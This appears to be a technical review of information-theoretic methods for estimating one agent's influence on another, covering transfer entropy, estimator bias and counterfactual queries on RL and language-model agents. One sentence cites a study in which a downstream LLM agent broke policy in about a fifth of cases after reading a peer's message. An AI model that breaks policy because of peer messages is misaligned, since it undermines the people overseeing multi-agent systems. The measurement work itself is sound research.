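# Estimating one agent's influence on another from limited data and learned models

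## What is being estimated when one agent's influence on another is measured?

Influence estimation measures how much one agent's behaviour changes another's. An agent is a decision-maker, such as a bird in a flock, a region of a brain, or a computer program that learns to play a game with others. Much of the method comes from physics and neuroscience. Researchers who train groups of artificial agents have since adopted it to study those agents or to reward them for influencing one another. Investigators in any field rarely know the probabilities needed to calculate influence exactly, so they have to estimate it from a finite record of behaviour or a learned model of one of the agents.

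The *source agent* is the one whose influence is being measured, and the *target agent* is the one whose behaviour it may affect. Each follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. Running the agents together produces a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states and actions, where a state is the condition of the environment at one step. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) treats an agent as a random process, a series of draws from probability distributions, and its recorded behaviour as one outcome of that process. Influence is then a relation between distributions, and information theory provides tools for comparing them.

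### From entropy to transfer entropy

Here X is the source's action, Y is the target's action and p is a probability. Logarithms to base 2 give results in bits and natural logarithms give them in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an action before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log p(y | x) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

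*KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be read as the number of extra bits a code uses when it was designed for q but the true distribution is p. Swapping p and q usually changes the value, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) lists treating it as one among common misuses.

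*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The right-hand form is a KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if X and Y were independent, so mutual information vanishes exactly when they are. *Conditional mutual information* is how much one variable tells about another once a third, Z, is known:

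I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Both quantities are symmetric in X and Y, which is awkward for a study of who influences whom. Comparing the source's action now with the target's action one step later gives a direction of sorts, but two agents with a shared history will look connected under that comparison even if nothing passes between them. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced *transfer entropy* in 2000 to deal with this:

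T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log [p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y)]

Here y′ is the target's next action, y stands for the target's last k actions and x for the source's last l actions. The numbers k and l are the *history lengths*, and raising them makes the estimate hungrier for data. Transfer entropy is how much the source's past tells about the target's next step beyond what the target's own past tells. In spite of its name it is "not an entropy proper but a conditional mutual information", as the review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out. It equals I(Y′; X past | Y past), which is the difference between two conditional entropies:

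T(X→Y) = H(Y′ | Y past) − H(Y′ | Y past, X past)

That last form is the easiest to calculate with.

### Two examples with known answers

An estimation method is easiest to judge when the true value is known, so this report uses the same two small cases for all the methods.

In the discrete example the source picks 0 or 1 at each step with equal probability, whatever happened before. At the next step the target copies that action with probability 0.75 and otherwise does the opposite. One step of history for each agent is enough. Someone who knows only the target's last action learns nothing about its next one, because the last action depended on an older and unrelated choice by the source. The uncertainty without the source is therefore a full bit. Someone who also knows the source's last action faces a choice with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, whose entropy is

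H(0.75) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811 bits

The transfer entropy from the source to the target is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits, less than a fifth of the maximum, even though the target copies the source three times out of four. In the other direction it is exactly zero, because the source ignores the target, which provides a second known value for checking an estimator.

In the continuous example the source emits independent values x from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The target's next value is x plus noise, which is also standard normal and independent of everything else. For continuous variables an integral over the density replaces the sum in the entropy formula, and a normal variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). Without the source, the target's next value has variance 2, one unit from x and one from the noise. With x known, only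 the noise remains, with variance 1. So

T(X→Y) = ½ ln(2πe · 2) − ½ ln(2πe · 1) = ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats = 0.5 bits

For jointly normal processes, the constants in the entropies cancel, and transfer entropy is half the logarithm of the variance of the prediction error without the source divided by the variance with it. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved this in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. Transfer entropy is therefore half of Granger causality, an older measure from econometrics that compares the same linear forecasts.

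### Three quantities that share one name

The literature uses "influence" for at least three things. They agree in the discrete example as it stands, so changing the example can show how they differ.

One of them is the change that a particular action makes to the target's action distribution. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a training reward on it for agents that learn by trial and error. They take the target's distribution given what the source did, and compare it with the distribution averaged over everything the source might have done:

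D( p(y | x, s) ‖ p(y | s) ), where p(y | s) = Σ p(y | x̃, s) p(x̃ | s)

Here, s is the situation the target faces, and x̃ ranges over the source's possible actions. A *counterfactual action* is one the source could have taken but did not.

The average of this divergence over the source's actions, weighted by how often the source takes each one, is the conditional mutual information I(X; Y | S). It describes the relationship between the two agents in that situation rather than the effect of a single action. The remaining quantity, transfer entropy, is how much the source's past improves prediction of the target's next action in logged data, beyond what the target's own past provides.

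Now let the source in the discrete example develop a preference for 1, and leave the target's policy alone.

| Probability that the source picks 1 | Effect of action 1 (bits) | Effect of action 0 (bits) | Average effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.620 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 |

The source still chooses without regard to the past, so the transfer entropy equals the average effect in every row. When the source picks one action 90 per cent of the time, that action barely shifts the target's distribution from its usual shape, while the rare action shifts it a lot. In the bottom row the source never picks 0, so the average effect is zero, even though the target would respond to a 0 as readily as before.

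So the average and the predictive gain depend on how the source behaves as well as on how the target responds. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*, found the same dependence in a simulated flock, where each particle turns towards its neighbours by a known amount. They use "influence" only for that response within the follower. With the interaction strength held constant, noise in the influencer's heading raised transfer entropy and noise in the follower's heading lowered it. Similarly, in the continuous example, doubling the spread of the source's values raises the result from 0.347 to 0.805 nats, while doubling the spread of the target's noise instead lowers it from 0.347 to 0.112 nats. In both cases, the target still adds x to its noise.

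Measured influence is also low when the target hardly varies. Papadopoulos and Psannis measured the mutual information between what agents observed and what they did in a repeated social dilemma. One group of agents had evolved to cooperate in only 0.3 per cent of rounds, so their actions had just 0.030 bits of entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. Agents with a fixed tit-for-tat rule averaged 0.880 bits in the same game. A mutual information near zero is hard to interpret unless the entropies of the actions are reported with it.

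### Prediction and cause

Transfer entropy measures how much a forecast of the target's next action improves when the source's past is included. The forecast can improve because the source drives the target or because something else drives both. Interpreting the improvement as a causal effect requires assuming at least that no unrecorded factor acts on both agents and that the calculation accounts for the target's other causes. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) calls the first assumption causal sufficiency.

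*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) describes the difference as one between knowing the source's state and changing it. Transfer entropy can be positive when changing the source would not affect the target, and zero when it would. Suppose a hidden signal flips at random between 0 and 1, the source copies it immediately, and the target copies it one step later. The source's last action then predicts the target's next one perfectly, and transfer entropy is 1 bit, but forcing the source to act differently would not change the target. Schreiber's simulations contain the reverse case. At one setting, two coupled lattice sites fell into a two-step cycle, and transfer entropy was zero because each site's past was already enough to predict its future. The sites were still coupled, so disturbing the driving site would have changed the other.

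The size of the gap depends on what the calculation conditions on. Lizier and Prokopenko worked with a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule from its own state and its two neighbours' states. They compared transfer entropy with *information flow*, a measure due to Ay and Polani that uses the probabilities one would get by setting the source's value instead of observing it. Information flow from one cell to the next was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy was 0.080 bits when they conditioned on sixteen steps of the target's history, and 0.193 when they also conditioned on the other neighbour. When they kept the other neighbour but cut the history to the single step that enters the rule, transfer entropy was 0.521 bits. An observational measure can therefore come very close to the interventional one, provided the analyst already knows the target's direct causes,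 which are usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

Correlation between the agents can also make the predictive measure differ from the causal response, even when every variable is recorded. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) showed that, for a two-variable linear system, the predictive measure equals the causal response multiplied by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between source and target at the same moment. The forecast made without the source already captures part of the source's effect through the target's own state, so the measure counts only the rest. In resting-state brain scans, the predictive measure fell 39.4 per cent short of the response when conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73.0 per cent short when conditioned on all the other regions too. Adding more variables,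 the usual defence against hidden common causes, can therefore make the underestimate larger.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) raise a more basic objection in *Information Flows?*, using the exclusive-or rule, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the target's next action is the exclusive-or of its own last action and the source's random last action, transfer entropy is 1 bit. But neither agent's past predicts anything alone, so they argue that the bit belongs to both together and the source has not "transferred" it. They accept transfer entropy as a reduction in uncertainty, but not as a flow of information. Their three-agent example is more troubling for anyone looking for influence. The target's action is now the exclusive-or of the last actions of two independent random agents. Transfer entropy from either one to the target is zero, even though changing either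 one's action would always change the target's, so a search that tests agents in pairs would miss both influences.

These difficulties don't arise in the two running examples, where the source acts at random and independently of the target's past, and nothing else acts on the pair. In both examples, predictive gain therefore equals average causal effect, so any error in an estimate comes from the estimator.

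### Estimators, bias and variance

An *estimator* is a procedure that turns a dataset into a guess at an unknown quantity. Write T for the true transfer entropy, T̂ for the guess and E for the average over many datasets of the same size from the same agents. Then

bias = E[T̂] − T

variance = E[(T̂ − E[T̂])²]

Bias is the average error, and variance is the spread of the results around their own average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Bias and variance have to be reduced in different ways, because averaging the results from a hundred short logs removes most of the variance but none of the bias.

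For transfer entropy, the dataset consists of triples, each holding the target's next action, the target's recent past and the source's recent past. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a window slides along the trajectory and T steps with history lengths k and l yield T − max(k, l) triples. A hundred steps of the discrete example give 99 triples. Pooling the triples makes sense only under *stationarity*, the condition that the probabilities governing the data do not change over the period. Without it, as Wibral and colleagues explain, the probabilities at a given moment have to be estimated from repeated runs of the whole system, or from other moments at which the process is known to repeat. Agents that are still learning change their policies, so they violate stationarity by default.

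For discrete actions, the obvious method is the *plug-in estimator*, which counts frequencies and puts them into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. Wibral and colleagues warn that this almost inevitably leads to serious bias. The reverse direction of the discrete example shows why, since the true value there is zero and a plug-in estimate cannot be negative. Chance patterns in the counts can therefore push the estimate above the true value but never below it.

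### What the investigator can get at

Which method makes sense depends mostly on the investigator's access to the target.

With *policy access*, one can query the target's actual policy to find what it would do under a different input. In the discrete example, two queries are enough. The policy gives 0.75 for one source action and 0.25 for the other, and the influence can be calculated from these values and the source's own probabilities without sampling error. This works even for actions the source never takes, as with the source that always picks 1. Jaques and colleagues got this access through centralized training, in which the software that trains the agents can read all of their policy networks. Everything else that affects the target's choice has to stay fixed between queries, including its current observation and the internal memory it carries over from earlier steps.

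When an agent's policy is inaccessible but its behaviour can be observed, an investigator can train a *model of other agents*, a network that learns from observed actions to predict what the others will do, and use it to estimate the same counterfactuals. The model produces a prediction for any input, but its predictions for actions the source has never taken are extrapolations. The error in the influence estimate then includes the model's error.

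In the remaining case, the investigator has only a fixed log, as outsiders commonly do. Transfer entropy is the natural measure here because it can be estimated from the log alone. For discrete actions, the investigator can count. For continuous ones, Lizier (2014), in *JIDT*, notes that sorting the values into bins is fast but likely to sacrifice accuracy. The alternatives use distances between data points or train a neural network. No estimator can make up for events missing from the log. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when inflammable material is nearby. If the two never coincide in the log without some other trigger for the fire, transfer entropy cannot reveal the link. Similarly, when the source always picks 1, the estimated influence is zero however long the log is, although two queries to the policy would show otherwise.

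## What can be computed when the other agent's policy can be queried?

With policy access, measuring influence at a given moment is mostly arithmetic. The formula of Jaques and colleagues takes four steps to calculate:

1. Store everything the target's policy received as input at that moment, and read off its action probabilities p(y | x, s), where x is the source's actual action and s is the situation.
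2. Replace x with each alternative x̃, leave the rest of the input alone, and read off p(y | x̃, s).
3. Average all these distributions, including the actual one, weighting each by the probability p(x̃ | s) that the source would take that action. The result is the *marginal policy* p(y | s).
4. Take the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the marginal one. If there are several targets, add up their divergences.

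Suppose the source in the discrete example has just played 1. The target now plays 1 with probability 0.75, and after a 0 it would have done so with probability 0.25. Both source actions are equally likely, so the marginal policy plays 1 half of the time, and

D = 0.75 log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits

By symmetry the result after a 0 is the same.

The marginal policy averages the target's responses to the source's different possible actions. Jaques and colleagues describe it loosely as the target's policy if it did not consider the source, but a target that received nothing from the source might behave in a way that matches none of those responses. This difference becomes important with language models.

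### Why the average is a conditional mutual information

Weight the divergence for each source action by how often the source takes it, and write out the sum:

Σₓ p(x | s) D( p(y | x, s) ‖ p(y | s) )

= Σₓ Σᵧ p(x | s) p(y | x, s) log [ p(y | x, s) / p(y | s) ]

= Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y | s) log [ p(x, y | s) / ( p(x | s) p(y | s) ) ]

= I(X; Y | S = s)

The second-to-last step uses p(x | s) p(y | x, s) = p(x, y | s), and multiplies the numerator and denominator by p(x | s). Averaging over situations then gives I(X; Y | S). The identity holds only if the marginal policy and the outer average use the same weights. In practice, Jaques and colleagues compute the divergence for the action the source took at each step and average over many trajectories, which approaches the same quantity. They use the single-action value as the reward because an agent can learn from it which of its actions had the effect.

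They also tried a version that uses only the action the target took, log [p(y | x, s) / p(y | s)]. It has the same average as the KL divergence but is much noisier. In the discrete example it equals 0.585 bits when the target copies the source and −1 bit when it does not, so an investigator would need about 1,300 steps to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. The KL divergence is 0.189 bits at every step, because it averages exactly over the target's possible choices.

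### What has to stay fixed

Of everything that has to stay the same between queries, the target's memory is the easiest to forget. The agents in these experiments contain an LSTM, a network layer that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Jaques and colleagues therefore write the more accurate formula with that state, u, on both sides:

D( p(y | x, s, u) ‖ p(y | s, u) )

Omitting u can make an action appear to have influence it lacks. For example, a target may respond only to what the source did ten steps ago, while the source tends to repeat itself. If the investigator pools over the target's memories, the source's current action will appear to matter because it is correlated with the older one. Holding the memory fixed correctly gives the current action a measured influence of zero.

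The basic version also requires the source to act first within each step, and the target to see that action before choosing its own. If each could respond to the other in the same step, the causal diagram would contain a cycle. With more than two agents, the influencers and the influenced must be separate groups, and all the influencers must act first. This version therefore can't measure mutual influence.

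Measuring the effect on the target's next step removes that restriction but introduces confounding, because the earlier state of the environment affects both the source's action and, indirectly, the target's later one. According to Jaques and colleagues, conditioning on the source's own view of that earlier state is enough to remove this confounding. The investigator can't also condition on the target's state and memory one step later, because the source's action works partly through them. Instead, the investigator has to work out what the target would have seen and remembered had the source acted differently, either by running the environment again or by learning a model of the other agent. An explicit message avoids this problem because it enters the target's input directly, where the investigator can change it.

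### Errors that remain with full access

The most awkward choice is the distribution over counterfactual actions, because changing the weights changes the result, just as changing the source's own preferences did earlier. When the source in the discrete example plays 1, equal weights give 0.189 bits, but comparing 1 only with the unplayed 0 gives 0.792 bits for the same target policy.

Even "the source's own policy" is ambiguous when the agents see different things. In one of the games that Jaques and colleagues used, an influencer had learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the target could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the target's view. The move was informative because the target was uncertain beforehand whether it would happen. But the influencer had seen the apple and was very likely to move, so weighting its actions by their probabilities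 given its own view would make the marginal policy almost identical to the actual one, and the influence would nearly vanish. The main formula uses the target's view, but the derivation in the supplement conditions on "all relevant" background variables, which doesn't settle whether these include the source's observation. For an audit, the target's view seems the better choice, because the measure then counts it as influence when the source passes on something the target did not know.

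Sampling the alternatives adds another error. Listing every alternative is easy with two actions but impractical when an action is a paragraph of text, so investigators draw K alternatives from the source's policy and average the target's responses to them. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so noise in the marginal policy raises the result on average. In the discrete example, the expected result is 0.396 bits with one draw, 0.238 with four and 0.207 with ten. With ten draws, individual results still have a standard deviation of 0.12 bits. If the target's probabilities are readable, a target that ignores the source gets exactly zero from any number of draws, because all its responses are identical.

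An average also covers only the situations the agents visited, and influence may be concentrated in a few of them. When Jaques and colleagues gave agents a communication channel, an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. If a target responds to the source in one situation in a hundred, and situations arise independently, a run of 50 steps will miss the response with probability 0.61. Policy access helps because the investigator can construct the missing situation and query the policy there, if they know which one to construct.

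Finally, a query about the next action misses delayed effects. If the target copied the source after two steps instead of one, the calculation above would return zero at the first step. It also misses influence that bypasses the target's choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, measure the effect on the target's next state instead:

I(S₂′; S₁, A₁ | S₂, A₂)

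Agent 1 is the source and agent 2 the target, S and A are their states and actions, and S₂′ is the target's next state. Wang and colleagues' measure captures the influence of a source that opens a door or blocks a corridor, whatever the target decides to do. But it conditions on the target's action, so it leaves out influence over which action the target chooses. If the target's state in the discrete example consists only of its own latest action, the measure is zero, because the chosen action determines the next state. The two measures complement each other. Wang and colleagues' measure also requires the environment's transition probabilities, which querying the target's policy cannot provide.

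### When the policy returns actions but no probabilities

A language model behind an interface often returns only text. The investigator can still fix the situation, change the source's action and ask again, but has to estimate the response probabilities by repeating each query and counting the answers. This reintroduces sampling error, so the estimated influence can be nonzero even when the target ignores the source.

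The table gives the average plug-in estimate in the discrete example when the investigator draws n answers after each source action. In the right-hand column, the target plays 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the source did.

| Answers per source action | Average estimate, target copies 75% of the time (bits) | Average estimate, target ignores the source (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
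| 5 | 0.306 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.193 | 0.004 |
| Probabilities readable | 0.189 | 0 |

With one answer per action, two answers from an indifferent target differ half the time, and each difference looks like one bit of influence. With ten answers per action, the bias for the copying target is about 0.05 bits, but the estimates vary around their average by roughly 0.15 bits, nearly as much as the quantity being estimated.

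Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use the same estimator on teams of language-model agents. For a two-outcome response, they give the leading term of its bias as (k − 1)/(2C) nats, where k is the number of alternative messages and C is the total number of runs. For two alternatives with ten runs each, this formula gives 0.036 bits, close to the 0.039 in the table.

Free text makes the counting harder, because two long answers are almost never identical. If every answer is unique and each of k alternative messages gets the same number of runs, frequency counting returns log k, the largest value possible, even when the message made no difference. With four alternatives, that is 2 bits. The response therefore has to be reduced to something that repeats. Chen and colleagues tried the final answer and whether it was correct. Each reduction can only lose information,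 so the true influence on correctness is at most the true influence on the answer, which is at most the influence on the full text. At 150 points in a three-agent mathematics workflow, with four alternative messages and four runs of each, they estimated a mean influence on the final answer of 0.36 nats, or 0.52 bits, after correcting for bias.

Some models expose probabilities for individual words, but these are less helpful if the model reasons before it answers, because a reading taken before the reasoning can often differ from the final answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, forced models to answer immediately after reading other agents' messages and compared this with the answer each model eventually wrote. Among answers that changed during debate, the two agreed 65.4 per cent of the time for one model and 48.5 per cent for another.

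A difference in rates is simpler than an information measure and doesn't have this bias, because errors in the two directions cancel on average. In the discrete example, the target's probability of playing 1 is 0.75 after a 1 and 0.25 after a 0, a difference of 0.5. With ten answers per action, the estimate of this difference has a standard error of 0.19. Most recent work on language-model agents uses differences of this kind.

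In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's probability of choosing a label shifts after it reads a dissenting model's label and explanation. They tested seven models on three classification tasks, repeating each query ten times. Influence scores exceeded 0.5 for most pairs of models. Even a model that answers consistently on its own can be strongly influenced. One model gave the same label every time for 99.95 per cent of texts when it worked alone, but had an average influence score of 0.89 as a target on that task.

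Two details of the method need care with only ten answers per estimate. The standard error for a probability is √(p(1 − p)/10), which is zero whenever all ten answers agree, and a target that copies only three times out of four will produce ten agreeing answers in about 6 per cent of sets. The method also tallies positive and negative shifts separately, so random shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. A target that ignored the message and was equally likely to give either answer would still show an average absolute shift of 0.18. Both problems are smaller for nearly deterministic models, which most of those tested were, but one model gave mixed labels for 58 per cent of texts on one task.

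Using a threshold to decide whether information was influential doesn't remove sampling error. *Did the Model Use That?*, a 2026 paper on whether models can report which information they relied on, withholds one piece of information, draws four new answers, and labels the information influential or not according to how many match the original answer. If the model gives the original answer half the time with or without that information, all four draws will differ from it one time in sixteen, and the information will be wrongly labeled influential.

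### What to put in place of a message

Choosing a counterfactual is harder with language models, because "no message" is also an input, and the target may never normally receive it. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) ran the earlier agents in a team once, froze their output, and then gave the last agent the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format, keeping everything else the same. On tasks where the last agent already had a safe option available, it broke the policy in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the placebo and 1.0 per cent with no message. The effect of the real message is 16.4 percentage points relative to the placebo and 20.3 relative to no message. Zhu could not control the random seeds, so each combination of task and model ran five times. These repeats show how much the model's answers vary, but they are not new tasks, so the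 confidence intervals have to treat them as a cluster.

The baseline mattered more in Zhang and Emu (2026). *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* is about agents that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. With the smaller of two models on a set of arithmetic problems, adding the right message lowered accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. A message generated for a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right one recovered 5.17. A comparison with silence alone would have suggested that the channel hardly mattered. Zhang and Emu also compared the target's whole output distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. This equals the mutual information between the response and a fair coin flip that decides which of two messages the target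 gets, so it is the average influence defined by Jaques and colleagues, with the two messages weighted equally.

Chen and colleagues sample the alternative messages from the source's own policy. This is closest to the original formula and measures the effect of sending this message instead of another that the source might plausibly have sent. Deleting the message measures the effect of having the source there at all. In their mathematics workflow, deleting the message and replacing it with a fixed placeholder gave no detectable difference in the final reward, but Zhu did find a gap, so whether this choice matters has to be checked case by case.

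An investigator can also intervene earlier, by changing the source's instructions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compares runs where one agent is prompted to influence another with runs where it isn't. It reports the effect of the prompt separately from the shift in approval in runs where the agent attempted influence. That shift is closer to what most people mean by influence, but the source decides when to attempt it, so the attempts may come when the target was already easier or harder to influence.

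The rest of the prompt counts as part of the situation, just as the LSTM state did. In the experiments of Laustsen and colleagues, the target saw its own earlier answer next to the dissenting one. When they removed that earlier answer, the influence score for one pair of models rose from 0.13 to 0.76, but it stayed at 0.53 when the two models swapped roles. Their baseline also doesn't ask the target to reconsider, so some of the measured shift could come from being asked again. Batra and colleagues control for this with a condition in which agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's answer. They also found that presenting another agent's text, unchanged, as the target's own earlier answer multiplied the odds of the target adopting the other agent's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model.

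### Following an effect through the whole system

Measuring delayed effects requires rerunning everything downstream of the changed message. Chen and colleagues show that restarting from a recorded point is exact if the record contains everything that affects what follows, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next. Random components can be redrawn instead, but this adds noise. If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, such as a change in an outside database, the rerun may not measure the intended effect.

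In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) forced one of six agents to give a wrong or a correct answer and checked whether the team's final answer flipped between right and wrong. This test detects influence that passes through other agents and later rounds. But if the agents' answers are at all random, a flip between two single runs is weak evidence of influence. In the discrete example, the target's response differs in 62.5 per cent of paired runs when the source's action is reversed and in 37.5 per cent when the action is repeated, so only the difference of 25 percentage points is due to the source.

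In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) also argue against relying on single samples when studying one model's reasoning, and they measure a passage's effect by repeatedly regenerating the text after it. When similar content reappeared later, they had to keep resampling. Similarly, in a team, removing one message will show little effect if another agent independently makes the same point, even though the target relied on that point.

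## How is influence estimated through a learned model of the other agent?

When nobody can query the target's policy but its behaviour is visible, the source or an outside investigator can train a network to predict the target's actions and run the counterfactual calculation on that network. The arithmetic is the same as with policy access, but the probabilities are now estimates, and their errors don't average out.

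### The model of other agents

Jaques and colleagues gave each agent in a group of five its own *model of other agents*, so that the agent could compute an influence reward without access to the others' policies. The model is an extra set of network layers, including an LSTM, on top of the convolutional layer that processes the agent's view of the game. It takes in that view and every agent's latest action, and outputs a probability for each possible next action of every other agent.

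The model is trained to predict the actions that the other agents take next. At each step the loss is the cross-entropy −log q(y | x, s), where q is the model's probability for the target's actual action y. The loss is 0.415 bits if the model gave that action a probability of 0.75, and 2 bits if it gave it 0.25. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

To calculate its influence, an agent feeds the model each action it could have taken, then puts the model's predictions into the formula for policy access. The agent doesn't have to actually take these actions.

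The target responds one step later, which makes the prediction harder than it looks. In the meantime the environment changes, and the target sees the result and updates its memory. If s is the source's view, and s′ and u′ are the target's next view and memory, the true probability of the target's next action y′ is

p(y′ | x, s) = Σ p(y′ | s′, u′) p(s′, u′ | x, s)

where the sum runs over s′ and u′. The first factor is the target's policy. The second covers how the environment reacts to the source, and what the target remembers. The model never receives s′ or u′, so it has to learn their combined effect from the actions alone. If the source opens a door, a good prediction depends on whether the action really opens it, whether the target will see that, and whether the target was already heading somewhere else.

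A source that models the other agent itself can remove confounding by conditioning on its own view and memory, which an outside auditor without those observations can't do. But if it weights the imagined actions by its own policy, the estimate again hides its influence when it has seen an apple and is almost certain to move.

Jaques and colleagues expected an inaccurate model to give noisy rewards, so they counted influence only when the target was within the source's field of view, where predictions are more accurate. With access to the target's policy, they had counted it everywhere. In both of their games, the best settings they found also included training the model only on the actions of visible agents.

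The rule makes sense for training, but when used for measurement it replaces unknown values with zero. If the target in the discrete example were in view half the time, the average influence would fall from 0.189 to 0.094 bits even if neither agent's policy changed. An audit would do better to report the average influence across visible steps and, separately, the number of visible steps.

### Two estimates from the same model

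A trained model gives two estimates of influence that are easy to confuse. Here, q₁(y | x, s) denotes the prediction with the source's action, and q₀(y | s) denotes the prediction without it. q₀ can come from another network or from averaging q₁ over the source's actions.

The *implied influence* is the influence that would exist if the model were the target:

Σ p(x | s) D( q₁(y | x, s) ‖ q̄(y | s) ), where q̄(y | s) = Σ q₁(y | x̃, s) p(x̃ | s)

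An agent computes this estimate when it uses its model of the target to reward itself for influence. After training, the formula doesn't use the target's real behaviour.

The *held-out gain* is the improvement in prediction on steps that played no part in training:

G = E[ log q₁(y | x, s) − log q₀(y | s) ]

Here E is the average over real data. To see what G measures, split each model's average loss into the uncertainty that no model could remove and the model's own error:

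E[−log q₁(y | x, s)] = H(Y | X, S) + e₁, where e₁ = E[ D( p(y | x, s) ‖ q₁(y | x, s) ) ]

E[−log q₀(y | s)] = H(Y | S) + e₀, where e₀ = E[ D( p(y | s) ‖ q₀(y | s) ) ]

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

G = H(Y | S) − H(Y | X, S) + e₀ − e₁ = I(X; Y | S) + e₀ − e₁

The held-out gain equals the true value, plus the error of the model without the source, minus the error of the model with it. If s is the target's own past, the true value is the transfer entropy.

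Now take the discrete example, where the target copies the source with probability 0.75, and suppose that the model predicts copying with probability 0.85. The entropy of a 0.85 to 0.15 choice is 0.610 bits, so the implied influence is 1 − 0.610 = 0.390 bits, more than twice the true 0.189. On real data the model's average loss is

−0.75 log₂ 0.85 − 0.25 log₂ 0.15 = 0.860 bits

Without the source, the best prediction is 0.5 for each action, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so the held-out gain is 0.140 bits. The shortfall of 0.049 bits is e₁, the divergence of the true probabilities from the model's. The other error, e₀, is zero. The table repeats the calculation for other models.

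| Target's copying probability | Model's copying probability | Implied influence (bits) | Held-out gain (bits) | True influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.066 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.390 | 0.140 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.714 | −0.136 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.390 | −0.486 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying for influence rewards. The target ignores the source, but the agent would still give itself a reward of 0.390 bits per step. The held-out gain is strongly negative. True influence can never be negative, so a negative gain is a clear sign that the model is bad.

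Model error can also bias the implied influence upward, in addition to making it noisy. If half of all training runs produced a model at 0.65 and half a model at 0.85, the errors in the probability would cancel, but the average implied influence would be 0.228 bits, which is too high. When the target ignores the source, a model probability either above or below 0.5 produces positive implied influence.

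The held-out gain is safer because errors in the model with the source can only lower it. It still isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because errors in the model without the source raise it. If that model predicted a 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, e₀ would be 0.126 bits, and a perfect model of the target would then show a gain of 0.314 bits. This can happen when the model without the source is smaller, has had less training, or gets too little of the target's history. The gain also has sampling error. For the 0.85 model, the standard error is 0.034 bits after 1,000 independent held-out steps.

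The share of correct predictions is a poor substitute for either number. Models that give copying a probability of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 all predict that the target will copy, and all are right 75 per cent of the time, yet their implied influences range from 0.066 to 0.390 bits. Comparing predicted with observed frequencies does reveal when a model's probability is wrong, since the target copies in only 75 per cent of the cases where the third model predicts 85 per cent.

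The same thing happens in the continuous example. Suppose the model gets the target's average response right but estimates the noise variance as 0.8 instead of 1, as an overfitted network might. The implied influence is then ½ ln(1.8 / 0.8) = 0.405 nats, which is above the true value of 0.347, while the held-out gain is 0.333, which is slightly below it.

### Comparing forecasts with and without the source

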